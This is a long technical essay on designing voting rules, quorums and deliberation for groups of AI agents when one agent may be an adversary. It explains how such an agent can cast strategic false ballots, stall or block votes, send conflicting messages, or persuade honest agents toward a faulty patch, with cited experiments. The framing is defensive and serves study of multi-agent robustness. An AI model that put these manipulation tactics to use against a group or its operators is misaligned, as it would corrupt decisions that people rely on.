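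Elkind, Grandi and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation*, point out that the theorem doesn't predict when voters will manipulate either. Some voters prefer to be honest, and several would-be manipulators can interfere with one another. This offers little protection to a group with one adversary. If the other four agents always report honestly, the adversary is in exactly the position the theorem describes and doesn't have to consider anyone else's tactics. Slinko and White also proved that under every rule the theorem covers, some false ballots are safe, meaning that the voter gains by casting one and can't end up worse off however many like-minded voters cast the same ballot.

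### Ways around the theorem, and what each one costs

A designer can either drop one of the theorem's conditions, or accept that false ballots can work and try to make effective ones hard for an agent to find.

The simplest approach is to let only two options win, as in a majority vote between two patches. But someone first has to reduce four patches to two, and whoever does so has considerable power over the result. A series of two-way votes doesn't avoid the problem, because any of the four patches can still win the series, so the theorem applies again. An agent might vote for a weak patch in an early round so that its favourite meets an easier opponent later. A program could choose the two patches instead, for example by keeping those that pass the most tests. Then no member would have that power, but D might well be chosen, since it passes every test the agents can see.

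A second way is to restrict what the agents may prefer. Suppose the group has to decide how many seconds a program should wait for a reply. Each agent has a best value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If each agent reports its best value and the group takes the median, no agent can gain by reporting a false value.

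Suppose the reports are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 100. Their mean is 29.2 and their median is 12. If the last agent wants the result to be 100, reporting 1,000 wouldn't move the median, and reporting a number below 12 would move it further from 100. If the group used the mean instead, the same agent could get a result of 50, for example, by reporting 204.

The median also limits an adversary that has no preferred value and only wants to do damage. With honest reports of 10, 11, 12 and 13, a fifth report can't push the median below 11 or above 12, whatever the adversary's preferences. The median is therefore a good default for any decision that comes down to a single number, such as an estimate, a score or a time limit.

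But patches don't usually lie on a line. One could order them by how much code they change. If every agent had a favourite and liked the others less the further they were from it in that order, the group could safely choose the median favourite. An agent that prefers both the smallest change and a complete rewrite to anything in between breaks this assumption. According to Menton and Singh, Arrow thought restricting preferences was the only reasonable compromise with his theorem. An operator would need to check whether the agents' preferences have this shape, because the median rule isn't guaranteed to be safe when they don't.

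Menton and Singh cite a related result by Brams and Fishburn that approval voting is immune to strategic voting if every voter sorts the options into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, and doesn't care which option within a group wins. This assumption may be realistic when the only question is whether a patch works, but not when agents prefer one working patch to another, as the two supporters of B did.

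A third way is to have each agent name its favourite, then have the program draw one ballot at random and follow it. A ballot matters only if the program draws it, and in that case the agent wants it to show its true favourite, so lying never helps. Gibbard showed in 1977 that strategyproof rules that use chance are all mixtures of rules that depend on a single voter's ballot and rules that allow only two possible winners, so randomness adds few new kinds of rule.

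Under a random ballot, an adversary in a group of five gets its way at least one time in five, even if all four honest agents agree on A. Under plurality it would never win against them. A random ballot removes any reason to lie because each agent has a fixed chance of deciding the outcome, but an adversary can still use that chance by voting for what it really wants. The method would be a poor way to choose a security patch, though it's a fair way to split a benefit among agents that serve different teams.

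### Why computational hardness protects little in a small group

The remaining option is to choose a rule under which useful false ballots exist but are hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this in 1989. For some rules, finding such a ballot is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

This offers little protection when there are few options. A voter can rank four options in 24 ways and five in 120. As Conitzer and Sandholm note in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, a voter that knows the other ballots can try every possible ballot and see who wins. An adversary that only wants to keep A from winning can test even fewer. With four options under Borda or Copeland, it needs to test only three ballots, each with a different rival first and A last. If none of these stops A from winning, no other ballot will.

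Conitzer and Sandholm found hard cases with few options, but these involve several colluding voters whose votes carry different weights, so the difficulty doesn't apply to a single adversary with one vote. Under Borda with three options, for example, working out how the colluding voters should vote can be as hard as splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

Uncertainty about the other ballots seems more promising. Conitzer and Sandholm show that, under weak assumptions, it makes the problem hard for a single voter too. Dey (2016), in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, reaches a similar conclusion for many common rules when a voter has only partial knowledge of the other ballots. However, these results also concern how the work grows. In the running example, the four honest agents can submit 331,776 combinations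 of rankings. An adversary could test each of its own 24 ballots against all of them, weighting each combination by its likelihood, in about 8 million counts, which a computer can do easily.

Hiding the ballots until everyone has voted is still worthwhile, because the adversary then has to guess how the others will vote. That guess may be good if the adversary can run the same model as the honest agents and use its output to predict their votes, since Li and Hai found that copies of one model make very similar choices.

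Hardness also describes the worst case, so a rule that is hard to exploit in a few contrived situations may be easy to exploit in most others. Mossel (2020) makes this objection in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* and surveys proofs that manipulation is typically easy. Those proofs begin with how often a false ballot can work at all, a question the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open.

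### How often a false ballot pays

To answer it, mathematicians usually assume that every voter picks a ranking at random. For three options, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is very close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, deal with four or more options, for rules that treat all options alike. They prove that the share of manipulable combinations is at least

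10⁻⁴ × ε² × n⁻³ × q⁻³⁰,

where n is the number of voters, q is the number of options, and ε is the smallest share of combinations whose winner would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship.

For five agents and four options, this bound is less than one in 10^24. The original theorem already guarantees at least one manipulable combination in 8 million, so the operator of a small group learns nothing new from the formula. Mossel and Rácz removed the condition that the rule treat all options alike, but their bound is even smaller. They say it isn't tight and that they didn't try to improve it. These bounds matter because they fall slowly. As voters and options are added, no rule, however clever, can make the share of manipulable combinations shrink exponentially.

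For a small group, we can count directly how often a false vote helps. If five agents rank four options at random and vote by plurality, with a fixed order for breaking ties, the chance that a given agent can gain from a false vote is 29/256, or 11.3%. A false vote can help only when the other four votes split 2–2 or 2–1–1. If three of the other four agents agree, the fifth cannot change the winner. Honest agents that look at the same evidence agree more often than random ones do, so the real figure should usually be lower.

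According to a summary by Slinko and White, if voters choose independently, the chance that manipulators can change the outcome falls towards zero as the group grows, unless the number of manipulators grows faster than the square root of the number of voters. AI agents' votes often aren't independent, so this may not hold for them.

An adversary may also control several agents. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) compares the standard ranked rules by how often voters acting together can change the outcome. The rates varied a lot between datasets, but the order of the rules from most to least vulnerable stayed much the same. That order can help an operator who has no past votes to test a rule on.

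Another way to compare rules is by how much a lie is worth. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) counts how many extra copies of its honest ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as with its best false ballot. In the running example, one more agent with the ranking B, A, C, D would produce a 15–15 tie under Borda, and two more would make B win 18–17, so the lie was worth two honest votes. Berker and colleagues prove that the maximum under Borda with m options is m − 2, however many voters there are, so a lie can be worth at most two votes with four options.

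To do as well honestly as it could by lying, a voter may need many extra copies of its true ballot. The number can be as high as about half the electorate under plurality, and as high as the number of other voters under instant-runoff. Berker and colleagues give an instant-runoff example with thirteen voters and four options. One voter's false ballot saves its third choice from early elimination, and that option then collects the ballots of another eliminated option and wins. To be sure of doing as well honestly, the voter would need twelve extra copies of its true ballot under instant-runoff, but only two under Borda.

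By this measure, Borda is the best rule available. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule which treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a lower maximum than m − 2 for every size of group. This is consistent with Borda's bad reputation, because the measure covers only the worst case, not how often a lie helps the voter. The measure matters most where an owner can easily add agents or buy voting weight, since a lie under Borda then gains the owner little more than a few extra honest ballots would. For an operator with a fixed list of five agents, how often a lie helps matters more.

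In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) come closest to measuring both the frequency and the difficulty of manipulation. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast false ballots that benefit the voter under eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received only limited information about the other voters, such as how many ranked each option first. They scored a ballot by how much it improved the result for the voter, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst options.

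Borda was easy to exploit. Networks learned to profit from it even when given only the winner of each two-way contest, and fairly small networks were enough. Plurality was also highly manipulable. Instant-runoff resisted networks with limited information well, although a manipulator with access to every ballot could exploit it more than it could some other rules. Even under instant-runoff, a network given only the winner of an honest vote could get 30% to 40% of the gain possible with full information.

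Two less familiar rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, did best overall. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat in a two-way contest is the smallest. Split Cycle cancels the narrowest defeat in each circle like the one with A, B and C above, then elects whatever is left undefeated. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and options at random on a two-dimensional map, with voters preferring nearby options, even the best networks couldn't profit from manipulating either rule. The study doesn't show how Copeland and approval compare, because they weren't among the eight rules tested.

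The same experiments are further evidence against relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation. Finding a false ballot that elects a chosen option is NP-hard under the Nanson rule when the number of options can grow, but neural networks learned to gain from false ballots under that rule in two of the three kinds of election. Some rules were less manipulable with an odd number of voters. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, was barely manipulable with eleven voters but more so with ten, because an even number allows exact ties between two options.

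For a small group that has to rank several patches, Minimax or Split Cycle with an odd number of agents looks like the best-supported choice. Instant-runoff is a reasonable second choice if the ballots stay hidden. Plurality is simpler, and it's safe when more than half of the group are honest agents voting for the same patch. Borda is hard to recommend for a group that may contain an adversary. These comparisons cover only resistance to false ballots, not how often each rule finds the right patch when everyone is honest.

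### Whether language models find useful false ballots

The networks in that study trained for one task, whereas a language model in a repair group would have to work out a false ballot from a description of the vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* sets out a test of this ability using 600 small elections, each with five voters and three, four or five options, under the five rules defined at the start of this section. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order, and then submits a ballot.

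A program checks every ballot the model could have submitted, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval sets, to determine whether a false ballot would have helped and which one would have helped most. A false ballot can help the model in half of the elections. The designers chose that proportion, so it doesn't indicate how often such chances arise naturally. The model gets one of four instructions: to vote by its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

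The abstract reports no model results, and neither does the rest of the paper. It gives only baselines for judging future results:

| Way of voting | Finds a useful lie when one exists | Casts a false ballot when none can help |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Exact search | 100% | 0% |

The random voter finds a useful lie more than a fifth of the time by luck, so a model that scored 25% might not be reasoning about the vote at all. The second column would help show whether it is, because a model that lies only when lying can work is probably reasoning about the vote.

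A random ballot's chance of success also depends on the voting rule. On the manipulable elections, it was 29.9% under instant-runoff, 26.9% under plurality and 12.8% under Borda. Holliday and colleagues found nearly the opposite order for trained networks. A plausible explanation is that plurality counts only the first place on a ballot, so many different rankings work equally well, while a useful Borda ballot has to place several options correctly. Borda would then be weak only against a voter that calculates which ballot to cast.

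The paper found no peer-reviewed study that reported how often language models cast useful false ballots in a test like this, and no such measurement seems to have appeared since. Some evidence comes from the related problem of assigning partners. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people in comparable experiments, but they didn't reliably respond to the incentives. TTC, a strategyproof procedure under which honesty is an agent's best policy, didn't always produce more honest reports than EADA, which isn't strategyproof. An operator therefore can't predict from a rule's incentives alone whether agents will be honest or lie.

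Even a poor result on the benchmark would offer little reassurance about a deliberate adversary. Agents that repair software can usually write and run programs, and a short program can test all 24 rankings instantly. The adversary would still need to know or guess the other ballots, but it wouldn't need to reason well about votes.

With so few agents and options, the operator can also check whether a single false ballot could have decided the result. After a vote, a program can replace each agent's ballot in turn with each of the 24 possible rankings and recount, which takes 120 counts for five agents. If the winner never changes, no single false ballot decided the result, whichever agent is the adversary and whatever it really wanted. A 4–1 plurality vote passes this check, while a 3–2 vote fails it, because the adversary could have cast any one of the three winning votes. Results that fail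 are worth reviewing before the patch goes in, although failing doesn't prove that any agent lied.

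## Setting the majority needed when one agent may lie or stall

An operator can require a minimum number of votes before the group acts. Suppose the five agents vote yes or no on a single patch, which is adopted only if enough of them vote yes. Raising the minimum means that more honest agents must misjudge a bad patch for an adversary to get it adopted, but fewer must doubt a good patch for the adversary to block it.

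The table shows both risks, assuming honest agents each judge a patch correctly 80% of the time and err independently. The adversary votes for bad patches and against good ones.

| Yes votes needed | Bad patch adopted, all honest | Bad patch adopted, one adversary | Good patch blocked, all honest | Good patch blocked, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 18.1% | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
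| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 67.2% | 100% |

Under unanimity, the adversary can't force a bad patch through, because all four honest agents would have to misjudge it too. But unanimity also gives every member a veto, so the adversary can block every repair. Even if all five agents were honest, they would reject two thirds of the good patches, because a single mistaken vote blocks a patch.

The right threshold depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the old program is safe to run for another week, requiring four or five votes does little harm. But if the unrepaired fault is a security hole, an adversary's only goal may be to keep it open, and a high threshold makes it easier to block the repair.

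The threshold seems to make little difference to accuracy among honest agents. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 agents discuss questions until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed. On each of six sets of questions, the three thresholds scored within 3.5 points of one another. However, the two lower thresholds were the same in practice, at least as the paper words them, because two agents out of three (66.7%) meet both. Kaesberg and colleagues argue that requiring agreement makes it harder for any single agent to manipulate a group, but warn that it can also concentrate power in members with vetoes. Both claims are plausible, because the first is about forcing a decision and the second is about blocking one.

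### How unanimity affects honest voters

The table assumes that honest agents vote according to what they find, but a unanimity rule may give them a reason not to. An agent's vote changes the result only if the other four agents all vote yes. If good and bad patches are equally common, four honest yes votes make the odds 256 to 1 that the patch is good. An agent whose own check found a fault should lower those odds to 64 to 1, which still favours voting yes. If all five agents reason like this, they may approve a patch that several of them found faulty.

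In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed juries this way and concluded that unanimity can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often. People vote like this to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), which used groups of three and six, many subjects under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The model predicted individual votes better than group decisions.

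*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) reaches the opposite conclusion after adding mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is in each juror's interest, and under those conditions unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. If a patch fails the vote, a repair group could copy the mistrial by sending it back for another review instead of rejecting it. Language models responded unreliably to incentives in the matching experiments, however, which suggests that many don't reason about being pivotal at all.

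Honest agents can also refuse to change their positions. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve agents the characters and the murder case from the film *12 Angry Men* and required a unanimous verdict. No agent was an adversary, but 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. The instructions assigned each agent a starting vote in 12 of the runs, but five of the six runs without assigned votes also failed. The study is small, with three runs per setting, and the film's jurors are opinionated by design. Kaesberg and colleagues tested agents that had areas of expertise but no assigned opinions, and those agents needed only 1.42 rounds on average to reach the required agreement.

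### Why four agents can tolerate a liar and three cannot

So far, a program that everyone trusts has counted the votes. An open group whose agents belong to different owners may have no such program, so each agent has to count the votes it receives. An adversary can then tell one agent that it votes for A and another that it votes for D, so two honest agents that apply the same rule may reach different results.

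*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed how many members a group needs to reach agreement when some may lie or stall. It describes generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors, and engineers still call a member that may do anything "Byzantine". In the basic problem, one member sends its vote to the others. All honest recipients must settle on the same vote, and if the sender is honest, it must be the vote the sender cast. If the group can do this for every member's vote, all honest members end up with the same list of votes and can count it the same way.

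Three agents can't reach consensus if one of them lies. Suppose X sends its vote to Y and Z, which then tell each other what they received.

- If X is honest and votes for A, but Z is a liar, Z can tell Y that X voted for D. Y has to accept A, because that is what the honest sender sent.
- If X is the liar, it can send A to Y and D to Z. Z truthfully tells Y that it received D. Y now has exactly the same messages as before, so it accepts A again. By the same reasoning, Z accepts D, and the two honest agents disagree.

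Adding a fourth agent, W, solves the problem. X sends its vote to W, Y and Z. Each of them tells the other two what it received, then takes the majority of its three reports. If X is honest and Z lies, W and Y each have two correct reports and one false one. If X is the liar, the other three are honest, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same result. If no vote has a majority, they use a default the group chose in advance.

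In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to withstand f liars. For example, six agents can't withstand two liars. If they could, three agents could each simulate two of the six and withstand one liar, which is impossible. The number of messages also grows quickly. With this method, settling one vote takes 9 messages among four agents with one liar and 156 among seven agents with two.

Signatures that nobody can forge make the task easier, because a liar can no longer misreport what another agent sent. If X signs one vote for A and another for D, Y and Z can show each other the signed messages and see that X lied. They then hold the same two votes and can apply the same rule to them. Three agents can withstand one liar this way, and with enough rounds of messages the method works for any number of liars.

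This holds only if agents can tell when a message is missing. If messages may be delayed for an unknown time, an agent can't tell a silent adversary from a slow honest member, and the group needs 3f + 1 members again, even with signatures. A group whose members may stop working but never lie needs only 2f + 1. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this smaller number to language models by treating a wrong answer as if the agent had stopped. That's reasonable for honest mistakes when a trusted program counts the votes, but it doesn't protect against an agent that tells different members different things.

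### How large a quorum has to be

A quorum is the number of matching votes that makes a decision final. With four agents and one liar, the right quorum is three. Any two groups of three agents out of four share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest. An honest agent votes for only one patch, so A and D can't both get three votes, even if the liar votes for both. Because the three honest agents can form a quorum, the liar can't block them by staying silent.

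The same argument works for other sizes. In a group of n members, up to f of which may lie or stall, two quorums of size q share at least 2q − n members. This overlap must be at least f + 1 so that it always includes an honest agent. The honest members must also be able to form a quorum alone, so q can't be larger than n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1.

With five agents, one of them an adversary, only a quorum of four meets both conditions. The four honest agents can form that quorum alone only if they all vote the same way. If each is right 80% of the time, the adversary still blocks 59.0% of good patches, as the table shows. Seven agents with a quorum of five can tolerate one honest mistake as well as the adversary. On the same assumptions, this group blocks 34.5% of good patches and adopts 1.7% of bad ones.

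An operator who adds agents also has to raise the quorum. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found out why when they audited their own protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. The protocol issues a signed certificate once 2f + 1 agents agree on a verdict, where f is the number of adversaries it is set to tolerate. In their example, eight honest agents judge a claim and split five to three for "insufficient". Two adversaries vote "support", which ties the vote at five each. Five votes are enough for a quorum when f is two, and the published tie-break order favours "support", so the protocol certifies a verdict that most of the honest agents rejected.

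Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points. Another possible fix is to set the quorum with the overlap formula. For ten agents and two liars, it gives a quorum of seven rather than the five given by 2f + 1, which guarantees an honest overlap only in a group of exactly 3f + 1 members.

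### A common decision can still be wrong

Byzantine agreement guarantees that honest agents reach the same decision, but that decision can be wrong. If all the honest agents mistakenly prefer D, which opens a security hole, they will all adopt it. Lamport and colleagues don't define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of preferences, but if the honest agents split two against two between D and A, which removes the fault, D is clearly bad.

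Lamport and colleagues also assume that working processors produce the same output from the same input. Honest language models often don't, and when they do agree, it may be because they share an error.

A quorum can also accept a mediocre proposal. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) assumes that agents vote for a proposed answer if it is better than their own. In a group of five, the third-best answer would then win a majority, and the second-best would reach two thirds. A higher threshold therefore rules out more weak answers, but only if agents can tell which answers are weak.

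The overlap argument still works for language models because it depends only on how many votes each honest agent casts, not on how it chose them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the classical guarantees inapplicable, partly because the models' outputs are random and their reasoning is opaque, but the overlap argument doesn't depend on either. The survey's other objection is stronger. The classical calculation assumes a fixed, known number of dishonest members, and an attack that spreads from agent to agent can increase that number after the operator has set the quorum.

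Agents that keep reasoning can also change their votes. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the majority answer changes from 17 to 13 as the agents refine their solutions. An honest agent that votes for A in one round and D in the next could count toward a quorum for both. The counting program should therefore never combine votes from different rounds and should treat the first quorum as final.

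No quorum protects a group from persuasion. If the adversary convinces three of the four honest agents that D is safe, D gets four of the five votes without anyone breaking a rule. The formula accounts for the number of liars, but not for honest agents that vote the same way because they believed one.

### How often language models reach agreement

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language models can agree when they have no stake in the result. Each honest agent started with a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason visible to the others, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded only if all honest agents ended with the same number and one of them had started with it.

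Without an adversary, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Mentioning that adversaries might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents, with 25 runs per setting. They report that even a single adversary made the success rate collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and groups rarely settled on a corrupted value. This is only weak evidence that such groups are hard to steer, because the adversaries were told to prevent agreement, not to get the group to choose a particular number.

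The stopping rule probably contributed to the timeouts. With one adversary refusing to stop, six of the eight honest agents had to vote to stop, and with four adversaries, all eight had to. The instructions may also have contributed, because one line told honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line might wait forever for an adversary to agree. On the other hand, the adversaries had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't use the kind of lie that makes Byzantine agreement hard.

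A simple filter can help when the decision is a number. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model. In theory, such a group can withstand seven adversaries. With only two, it agreed in between zero and eight of ten runs, depending on how much randomness the model's settings allowed. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents told to cooperate may not follow it.

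When a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each update, the groups agreed in every run with two adversaries. Removing six from each end also worked, so an operator needs to know only an upper limit on the number of adversaries. Like a median, the filter protects against extreme reports. Anand and Pappas point out that their adversaries pushed towards the ends of the range, and that an adversary proposing numbers among the honest values could get past the filter.

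Filtering out unusual arguments is harder. Xu and colleagues measured how far each agent's written reasoning was from the centre of the group's. Honest explanations varied so much that the filter rejected more than a tenth of them, yet it accepted 90% of the attacks that tried to blend in. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents to a twentieth and made the attacks easier to distinguish. Asking agents for short, structured reasons may therefore help more than a better filter for free text.

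In GPT-4o experiments by Sun and colleagues, a single insider made groups less likely to agree. The researchers tested ten mixes of three honest agents (stubborn, suggestible or neutral), with 50 runs each. Groups agreed in 95% of runs when a neutral agent took the insider's place, 86% when the insider had only written instructions to disrupt the group, and 83% when the researchers had trained it to do so. The drop from 95% to 86% is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the two insiders is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

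The insider's effect varied widely between mixes. In the three mixes with at least two suggestible agents, the insider with written instructions reduced agreement from 97% to 77%. In the four mixes with no suggestible agents, agreement went from 92% to 89.5%, a difference that chance could explain. These comparisons may understate the harm, because the groups without an insider had to get four agents to agree instead of three.

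The insider's number didn't count towards agreement, so it could do damage only by influencing the others. If its number had counted under a unanimity rule, the insider could have blocked agreement in every run by refusing to join.

### Deadlines and what happens after them

An adversary that can't win a vote may still be able to stall it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Fischer and colleagues showing that if messages can take any length of time and one member may fail, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the group ever finishes. Most operators set a deadline to avoid this, but they then have to decide how to treat an agent that hasn't voted.

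Human groups have the same problem. Kaesberg describes a 1994 study in which a citizens' task force on public housing needed a two-thirds majority and failed after some members strategically stayed away. If silence counts as a no, an absent agent can help block a decision. If the program lowers the quorum when agents are absent, an adversary that can delay honest agents' messages could get a bad patch adopted with only a few votes. A fixed quorum is safer, provided the honest agents can reach it alone.

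A deadlock doesn't prove that the group contains an adversary. In tests reported in *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2025), knowledgeable agents converged in fewer rounds, while less informed ones struggled to agree. Sending the patch to a better-informed reviewer may therefore be more useful than looking for an adversary.

*L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, requires unanimity at first but accepts a supermajority of more than 66% when the discussion reaches its limit. One agent in a group of five can then delay a decision that the other four support but can't block it. The level of protection therefore depends on the fallback threshold, because an adversary with enough supporters to meet it can wait for the deadline. Operators should choose that threshold as carefully as if it were the only one. A random choice among the remaining candidates,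 as in the ARLArena procedure, is a poor fallback because it rewards stalling.

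## Deciding whether the agents discuss before they vote

A voting rule and a quorum limit what an adversary can do with its own vote. Discussion also lets it change other agents' votes. In the earlier vote between patches A and D, with four honest agents that are each right 80% of the time and one adversary, A wins 81.9% of the time without discussion. Each supporter of A whom the adversary persuades to switch takes a vote from A and adds one to D. If the adversary can switch one vote, A wins only when all four honest agents initially favor A, which happens 41.0% of the time. If it can switch two, A can never win.

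Honest agents can also use discussion to change votes. If they can always convince one mistaken colleague that D is unsafe, and the adversary persuades nobody, A wins whenever at least two of the four initially favor it, which happens 97.3% of the time. Whether a group should talk before it votes therefore depends on whether discussion more often corrects mistaken agents or misleads correct ones.

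The more accurate the agents are, the harder it is for discussion to raise their average accuracy, because there are more correct votes to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. At 80% accuracy, there are four correct votes for every wrong one, so discussion raises the average only if a wrong agent is more than four times as likely to switch to the right answer as a right agent is to switch to a wrong one. At 90% accuracy, a wrong agent must be more than nine times as likely to switch.

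### How much discussion adds to a plain vote

Discussion seems to add little when the agents are honest. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with majority voting on seven benchmarks and found that voting alone accounts for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

They explain this with a model in which each agent's belief shifts at random according to what it hears from the others. These beliefs form a martingale, meaning that the expected next value of each belief equals its present value. An agent may become more or less sure of the right answer in any one debate, but on average debate doesn't change its chance of being right.

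Discussion can also remove the independence that makes a group's vote more accurate than a single agent's. In the same example, five honest agents that vote without discussion are right 94.2% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and the talk leaves each agent's accuracy at 80%, the group is right only 80% of the time, because the five votes are now effectively one. Real discussions needn't be this harmful, and Choi and colleagues found that debate helped noticeably more when they biased the agents' updates towards correction.

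Other recent work is also sceptical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, tested 260 configurations with the same instructions, tools and computing budget, varying only the model's capability and how the agents were coordinated. Equal budgets matter because a debate uses far more text than a single answer, and a single agent could use the same budget to think longer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* examines debates in which agents defend opposing positions and debates in which they seek consensus, and finds that both suffer from what it calls debate hacking. This is plausible, since an agent can win an argument or reach agreement without being right.

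A plain vote is therefore a reasonable default even when nobody suspects an adversary. Discussion is easier to justify when agents hold different information, such as when only one has read the part of the program where D opens the hole. If the agents only vote, the others count that agent's conclusion without learning what it saw.

### What one arguing adversary can do

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a group with a persuasive adversary. Three agents running the same model first answered multiple-choice questions alone. In each of two further rounds, they read one another's answers and reasons and answered again, and then a majority vote was taken. One agent was told to argue for a given wrong answer and reminded in each round to keep to it. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.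 Amayuelas and colleagues measured the adversary's success by how far the group's accuracy fell and how much more often the other agents agreed with the adversary.

In the reported results, the adversary lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. That range combines the adversary's influence on the discussion with the effect of its vote, and in a group of three, one false vote alone does a lot of damage. The results for each round let us separate these effects. Agents gave their first answers before any discussion, so a majority vote on those answers is equivalent to a vote without discussion in a group that includes an adversary. The table averages the results across the four sets of questions.

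| Model running all three agents | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion | Honest agent before | Honest agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 67% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 23% | 56% | 31% |
| Yi 1.5 (9B) | 44% | 33% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen 1.5 (14B) | 41% | 27% | 49% | 35% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 37% | 18% | 48% | 26% |

For four of the five models, the group would have done much better to vote on its first answers without discussion. On the questions about misconceptions, agreement between the GPT-3.5 adversary and the honest agents rose from 23% to 63%, so the honest agents were moving to the adversary's answer in particular, not just drifting at random.

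The GPT-4o groups lost no accuracy on average. Discussion raised the vote's accuracy by 8.8 points on the legal questions and 2.6 points on misconceptions, and lowered it by about 6 points on each of the other two sets. But the adversary in each group also ran GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this test whether the model was hard to persuade or bad at arguing for a falsehood.

The GPT-4o adversary also often ignored its instructions. On the general-knowledge questions, it gave the correct answer 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. The vote's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%, while the honest agents' accuracy hardly changed (85% and 83.5%). Most of the loss probably came from the adversary following its instructions more often, and little from it persuading the honest agents.

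When the adversary could choose the most convincing of several drafts, the GPT-4o groups lost 5 points on the misconceptions instead of gaining 2.6 as before. Amayuelas and colleagues also tried groups of up to six agents, which were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still dropped by a similar amount from round to round. Groups that talked for up to nine rounds didn't recover, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer kept it. Warning agents that some of them might be trying to mislead the others helped in most cases but not for every model. However, Berdoz and colleagues found that mentioning possible adversaries made honest groups less likely to agree.

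*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same. A single adversary with coherent, confident and misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warnings again gave no reliable protection. Letting the adversary look up documents could also make its arguments more credible, even when the documents it found were poor. The range of accuracy losses and the remedies tested are so close to those in the earlier study that the agreement between the two is mainly evidence about one design.

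*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested newer models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max). Six agents exchanged answers to factual questions for five rounds. Without an adversary, they were right 98.6% of the time. When one agent introduced unsupported claims in the first round, accuracy fell to 78.1%. The paper counts an attack as successful if the average share of false claims at the end exceeds a set limit.

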